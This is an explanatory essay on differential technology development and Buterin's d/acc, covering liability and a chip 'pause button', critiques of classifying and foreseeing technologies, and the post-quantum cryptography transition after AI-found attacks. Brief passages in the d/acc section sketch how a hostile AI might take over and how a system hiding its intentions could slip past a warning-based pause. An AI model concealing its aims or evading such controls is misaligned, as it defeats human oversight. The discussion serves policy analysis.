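According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin wants to distribute defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He suggested splitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, across several countries so that no single organisation controls all of them. He also expressed sympathy for companies that publish their weights, which is where d/acc is hardest to reconcile with the paper. Attackers as well as defenders can use published weights, and nobody can recall them, so a funder who followed the paper would want to know before the release which defences exist.

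### Does d/acc leave dangerous technology alone?

In his first essay on d/acc, Buterin wrote that technologies favouring attack "should be discouraged", but he was uneasy about any slowdown, because industries depend on one another and even a decade's delay could be very harmful. People often summarize d/acc as differential technology development without the slowing down, which is about half right for that essay. For example, the show notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 2026 debate between Buterin and the e/acc leader Guillaume Verdon, describe d/acc as "accelerating more carefully".

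Buterin went further on AI. He ran nine small online polls in which people chose between delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone and giving one group a monopoly with a ten-year head start. A majority chose delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them, though people who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are not representative of the public. He then asked whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing, but he did not propose one.

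In the 2025 follow-up, Buterin admitted that he had given no specific strategy to "slow down the bad". The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that building defences would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might arrive in three, with superintelligence three years after that. He responded with two proposals.

The first was legal liability, which Buterin preferred to rules that apply above a certain training cost because such thresholds go out of date quickly. A Californian bill had covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million. Buterin would first make the users of AI liable, since they decide what to do with it, and then also the companies that develop and provide it, because a user might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. He also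 suggested making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do great harm. A laboratory would then have a reason to secure its machines, so a single rule would both discourage dangerous AI and speed up defences.

The second was a way to pause AI, which he would support if liability proved too weak. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer laptops, would stop working unless they received three signatures every week, each from a different major international body, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not keep one country's machines running while shutting down another's. The aim was to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

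Because of these proposals, the common summary has been wrong about d/acc since 2025. Buterin has continued to support the second proposal. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reported that he responded to US Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed moratorium on data centres by recommending a "pause button" for later use instead of a slowdown now.

The pause button also centralises power, which d/acc is meant to limit. Each of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI computing by withholding its signature. Under Buterin's safeguard, they could only stop everyone or no one. This makes favouritism difficult, but a body could still threaten a shutdown to get something else it wanted.

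### If the first failure is fatal

Buterin is optimistic partly because people have often used new technology to fix problems caused by older technology. London's long period of filthy air, which included the deadly smog of 1952, eventually ended, and the ozone layer is recovering. Buterin stressed that these recoveries took deliberate effort. People also had to survive the original problem, and a bad enough first failure would leave nobody to develop the fix.

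Buterin wrote that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave some survivors, but a hostile superintelligence might leave none. He therefore proposed treating AI with unique caution and strengthening defences against the ways it might take over. He listed three: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. The hardware pause would allow some time to build these defences, but not much, since he expected anything possible on a supercomputer to be possible on a laptop about five years later.

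Buterin's pause depends on a warning, because he imagined using it after AI systems had begun to do things that risked catastrophe. A system capable of hiding its intentions might give no such sign. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the balance of power between AIs stays the same if they all improve at the same exponential rate, but that a small lead grows if improvement itself keeps speeding up. A single large discovery could then let one developer make all the others before anyone catches up. Defences spread among many small groups would face an opponent they had not prepared for.

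### Can a voluntary culture of defence last?

A programme that relies on developers' good intentions is also vulnerable to competition. A company that gives up a profitable but risky product may lose to one that doesn't. Buterin made a similar argument against people who want to slow progress in general, saying that whoever cheats most will get ahead, but it also applies to his own approach.

Buterin's best evidence that a culture can last comes from Ethereum. The network is safer if no single program runs most of it, so its community urged people to switch away from the most popular one, Prysm, whose share fell from above 70 per cent to below 45 per cent. Buterin did not regard this as proof that social pressure is enough, because he said that keeping power spread out took constant effort, that many markets become monopolies anyway, and that a balance between superintelligent AIs would be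 even less stable. Users of one blockchain also share an interest in its survival, while rival AI companies may have no interest in each other's.

Buterin therefore wanted to make careful development profitable. Instead of telling AI developers to stop, he would ask them to build tools that extend human abilities, such as drawing software in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. In the paper's terms, such tools would be a substitute for AI that acts on its own. Buterin acknowledged that in a competitive world, groups that let machines decide would outperform those that insist on human control. He hoped brain-computer interfaces would eventually close the gap, so this part of d/acc depends on a technology that is far from ready.

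Def/acc, a programme run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, applies the commercial argument on a small scale by inviting founders to build companies around defensive technology. Founders can join without accepting Buterin's views on government or agreeing on which technologies to slow down.

Start-ups can supply only the defences that somebody will buy. Buterin acknowledged that avoiding central control "frustrates many traditional business models", and that the leading projects in most areas of d/acc, including vaccines, were proprietary. He proposed "deep funding" for work that benefits everyone but earns little. Jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other cases. If culture and money both fail, the 2023 essay allows for government intervention. d/acc would then rely on the same public institutions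 that Sandbrink and his co-authors addressed from the start.

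## Can anyone predict and steer technology well enough?

To change the order in which technologies arrive, a funder or government has to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, predict what each will do, and change its timing. Critics doubt all three steps. Their doubts about telling protective technologies from dangerous ones apply mostly to the older, wider idea of favouring defence. Their doubts about predicting effects and changing timing also apply to the Sandbrink–Hobbs paper, which makes the ability to do both a condition for using its approach.

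### Telling protection from danger

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argued in detail that people can't sort technologies reliably. He examined Bostrom's 2002 and 2019 definitions and the popular shorthand that people should favor work on defensive technologies over offensive ones.

One of his examples was the shield against long-range missiles that US President Ronald Reagan proposed during the Cold War. Each superpower held back from attacking partly because it expected the other to strike back. A working shield, though it looks purely defensive, would give a country less to fear from retaliation and so make it freer to attack first. Its rival would know this and might act rashly.

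Some people regard geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as protection against global warming. But in his 2019 paper, Bostrom warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals change the climate drastically on their own. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that geoengineering could disrupt the Indian monsoon and therefore the food supply of a large part of the world's population.

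When Nielsen discussed such cases with well-informed people, many said there was no ambiguity, but they disagreed about the answer. Some told him that brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive, and others that they were obviously offensive.

Judgements also change with time. In the paper that introduced differential technological development, Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it sooner could help with other dangers. It could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the wait between the first dangerous self-copying machines and the defences against them. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

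Nielsen objected that a superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspected that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an example of Bostrom's principle. He also wondered whether people judge by whichever danger is most discussed at the time, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and AI by 2024.

The argument persists, though. Nielsen himself was coming to think that using superintelligence for protection might be essential. Sandberg reported a version he called widely debated, which holds that a disaster becomes more likely the longer the world stays vulnerable to other technologies, so people should approach AI cautiously but quickly. He also wrote that disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. Accepting both points doesn't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

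Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, holds that no technology is inherently risky or safe. He argues that people create safety when they consciously aim for it, and may create risk as a side effect when they pursue something else, such as speed or abundance. A funder can therefore usefully ask what a technology's developers are trying to achieve. However, the missile shield doesn't fit Crawford's view well, since its supporters were aiming at safety.

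Nielsen's objection applies less to the Sandbrink–Hobbs paper than to Bostrom's principle. The paper's classes describe how one technology affects the risk from another, and Sandbrink and colleagues wrote in the final version of reducing "specific risks". A missile shield is defensive against an incoming missile, whether or not it makes war more likely. This makes technologies easier to classify, but a government deciding whether to build the shield still needs to know its overall effect. Sandbrink and colleagues left that question to the fuller assessment meant to follow classification.

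A technology can also protect some people while putting others at greater risk. A sport utility vehicle protects its occupants but shifts the risk onto people in smaller cars, as the writer of *Thinking Out Loud* pointed out before reading the paper. The writer added that a country with good defences might develop technology more aggressively, because it would be less exposed to the consequences. Even the paper's main precedent has this problem. *The low‐carbon risk society*, a peer-reviewed article from 2024, describes twelve trade-offs between risks for each of solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving renovations. Coal may still be far worse, but a funder who counts only the risk that a technology reduces will overrate that technology.

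Buterin had answered the general objection about two months before Nielsen published his notes. He accepted that people will classify some technologies wrongly and that a technology may play different roles over different periods. He compared defence to freedom. People argue over whether a welfare state reduces freedom through taxes or increases it by giving people less to worry about, but few conclude that freedom is a useless idea. He saw borderline cases as a chance to understand the principle better.

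That reply works well for flame-resistant building materials and aircraft safety engineering, which Nielsen also regarded as clear cases. It works less well for nuclear deterrence and superintelligence, which are among the largest dangers the principle is meant to address. Nielsen did not reject the principle, but he wanted a variety of independent people to re-examine regularly whether a line of work reduces risk.

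### Foreseeing what a technology will do

Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, has given an example that counts against foresight. In the 1960s, he wrote, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it openly. American engineers then translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg asked what hope anyone else has if Cold War censors could miss that.

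Crawford's examples suggest that people often worry about the wrong thing. When X-rays were new, there was a moral panic about men seeing through women's clothes, but nobody worried about burns or cancer. Even a correct warning may not help. Alexander Fleming foresaw that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed them for many years.

Sandberg answered that foresight is often, but not always, unreliable. He thought it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly good and that a new, long-lived poison in the environment is roughly bad. He also gave an example for each of his conditions for easier foresight. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that physicists could tell, long before anyone built nuclear weapons, how destructive they would be. The cost of reading DNA has fallen so steadily that people can already expect genomes to become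 almost impossible to keep private. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to observe accidents and develop seat belts and airbags.

In the stealth case, as Sandberg described it, the research concerned surfaces that radar cannot detect. The military use followed from that defining feature, but the censors still missed it. Experts' ability to foresee a danger does little to help a policymaker if the people in charge don't foresee it.

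AI is a harder case, although the paper considers it a promising one. Sandberg concluded in his chapter that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often mix good with bad. AI is one of the most general technologies. Some of its dangers are still easy to foresee, such as the new kinds of scam that Sandberg said language models make possible. A funder can prepare for scams without predicting AI's effect on society as a whole.

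Refrigerants are an example of a substitute that turned out badly. Manufacturers replaced ammonia, which is poisonous, with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much safer to have in a kitchen. CFCs met the paper's definition of a substitute, and a funder using its four classes at the time would have had good reason to support them. Scientists later found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and Sandberg now uses the replacements for CFCs as an example of a substitute.

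Waiting for better evidence can also make a technology harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains this dilemma, which is named after David Collingridge, a British historian of science. Early on, people can often change a technology easily but know little about its effects. By the time they know enough, companies and customers often depend on it. This is a problem for all attempts to govern new technology, including the responsible innovation tradition that the Sandbrink–Hobbs paper was meant to extend. Differential technology development avoids part of the problem, because a government can sometimes add a defence long after it has lost the chance to change the original technology.

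### What bans and subsidies have achieved

Sandberg reviewed many attempts to restrict technology and found none that was watertight. The table gives some of his examples.

| Restriction | Result | What helped or hindered it |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on advanced encryption in the 1990s | Largely failed | Code is easy to move, and trade over the internet was growing |
| Bans on recreational drugs | Production and use are still widespread | Many people want the drugs |
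| US ban on federal funding for research that harms human embryos, from 1996 | The field continued | Private funders and some states paid instead |
| Ban on blinding laser weapons, in force from 1998 | Widely supported | Few armies seem interested, though some use lasers that dazzle |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning | Appear to have worked | Demand is very low |
| Controls on nuclear weapons | Limited their spread | Key materials are hard to get, and governments applied political pressure |

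He concluded that a ban can work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Bans tend to fail under the opposite conditions, much as Bostrom had argued in 2002.

Most of the successes in the table involve things that hardly anybody wanted, so they are weak evidence that governments could slow down AI or genetic engineering. Nuclear weapons are the important exception, but they need rare materials and a lot of equipment. The weak evidence is a problem for both Bostrom's principle and the paper, since both include slowing dangerous technologies down, and especially for the paper's suggestion that governments might "halt" one.

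Nielsen thought Bostrom had dismissed bans too quickly. He wrote that locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also noted that opponents of nuclear power had probably prevented or delayed some reactor types by making them expensive to develop, without any direct ban. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, which allowed the US government to restrict China's access by pressuring one supplier. Nielsen guessed that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up, which would be enough time to build a defence if somebody is working on one.

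Restrictions can also slow the wrong people. Sandberg observed that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers and companies usually obey the law. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs, while criminals kept finding new ways to make them. A badly designed ban on risky biology could likewise hold back the scientists working on defences.

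People sometimes recommend speeding up protection because stopping a risky technology may be too difficult. Crawford disagrees with that reason. He argues that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely even if they could prevent them.

Solar power is the best evidence that support can change the timing of a technology. Each doubling of shipments cuts the price of a module by about 20 per cent, so three doublings roughly halve the price and ten cut it by almost 90 per cent. Early doublings cost the least because they take the fewest modules. If the world has bought 1,000 modules, a government can bring about the next price cut by paying for another 1,000, but once the world has bought a million, the same cut takes another million. Buterin credited this progress, like that on London's air and the ozone layer, to deliberate effort, in this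 case by engineers, companies and governments worried about the climate.

Other protective technologies may not follow the same curve. Sandberg noted that in some cases such curves partly reflect survivorship bias, since people study the technologies that succeeded. He also thought that research solves social problems most reliably when it improves a standardized technology that already exists, acts directly on the cause, and produces results that people can measure without much dispute. Solar panels meet all three conditions, but methods for giving AI systems the right goals arguably meet none yet.

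### Why one funder can be enough

Sandberg's argument for emphasising defence draws on the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can act on behalf of everyone. Suppose that fifty laboratories could each carry out a project that would do more harm than good, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all fifty refuse is 0.95 to the power of fifty, or about 8 per cent. There is therefore about a 92 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead, even though every laboratory means well and is usually right.

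Good projects benefit from the same arithmetic. If fifty funders each have only a 5 per cent chance of recognising a valuable defence, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will fund it.

This argument depends on sorting the technologies correctly, because a harmful project that looks protective also needs only one willing funder. Esvelt estimated that searching wildlife for unknown viruses would cause far more pandemics than it prevented, but a single funder who disagrees can pay for the search. Real funders also copy one another's choices, so fifty of them may provide far fewer than fifty independent chances that someone will fund a project.

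Defenders also can't rely on customers to pay. Nielsen argued that markets provide safety well when the danger is immediate and obvious to the buyer. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is distant, hard to measure or spread over many people. Refrigerator buyers had a reason to pay to get rid of ammonia, but little reason to pay to protect the ozone layer. Pandemics and other global catastrophes are mostly of the second kind, so the one willing funder will usually have to be a government or a philanthropist. Nielsen also mentioned taxes on risky activities as a way to change what companies find profitable.

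### A test case in encryption

Sandberg called quantum-safe encryption "one clear example" of differential technology development. A fully developed quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary one, could break nearly all current encryption. Cryptographers anticipated this and began designing replacements based on different mathematical problems. In the paper's terms, the replacements are a defensive technology. The example suits the approach unusually well because the danger follows from a defining feature of the machine, and nobody has to slow down quantum computing to avert it.

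The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted standards for this post-quantum cryptography and invited further candidates in 2022. One was HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when, in July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on it. An AI model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

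The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger keys remain impractical to break, but users would have to double the key size to restore the original security, and HAWK would then lose much of its appeal. Nobody had to replace HAWK, because it was still a candidate. The same attack would have been much more harmful if banks and websites had already depended on it.

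On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

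Neither company mentioned differential technology development, but the events support the case for it in a way that Sandberg did not predict. Cryptographers designed the new standards to resist quantum computers, but the standards were ready early and turned out to be useful against mathematical discoveries made with AI. So a funder may not need to forecast a threat exactly, provided that the defence doesn't share the weakness of what it replaces.

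Luck played a part in this, because AI could have found the serious flaw in the replacement instead, as it did with HAWK. Researchers completely broke an earlier post-quantum candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. WIRED reported on 30 November that forthcoming Anthropic research appeared to affect systems that could power post-quantum cryptography, in a post that appears in Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). NIST's practice of inviting several designs and letting experts attack them before adoption was therefore as important as starting early.

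Even this example is less clear than Sandberg suggested. In the same chapter, he listed encryption among the technologies whose overall value people dispute. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption because it worried about crime and national security. It now wants organisations to adopt stronger encryption as fast as they can.

Post-quantum cryptography existed before the threat it defends against, but adoption has been slow, and much of the internet had not yet adopted it. On 2 December, the National Security Agency told the operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the change. gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that AI companies had by then told the government about discoveries that affect cryptography in use. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight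 large technology companies supported the government's call. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to change their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

The NSA also urged operators to make their systems easier to change. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) described this agility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. An organisation that can replace its encryption quickly has some protection even if the experts chose the wrong standard.
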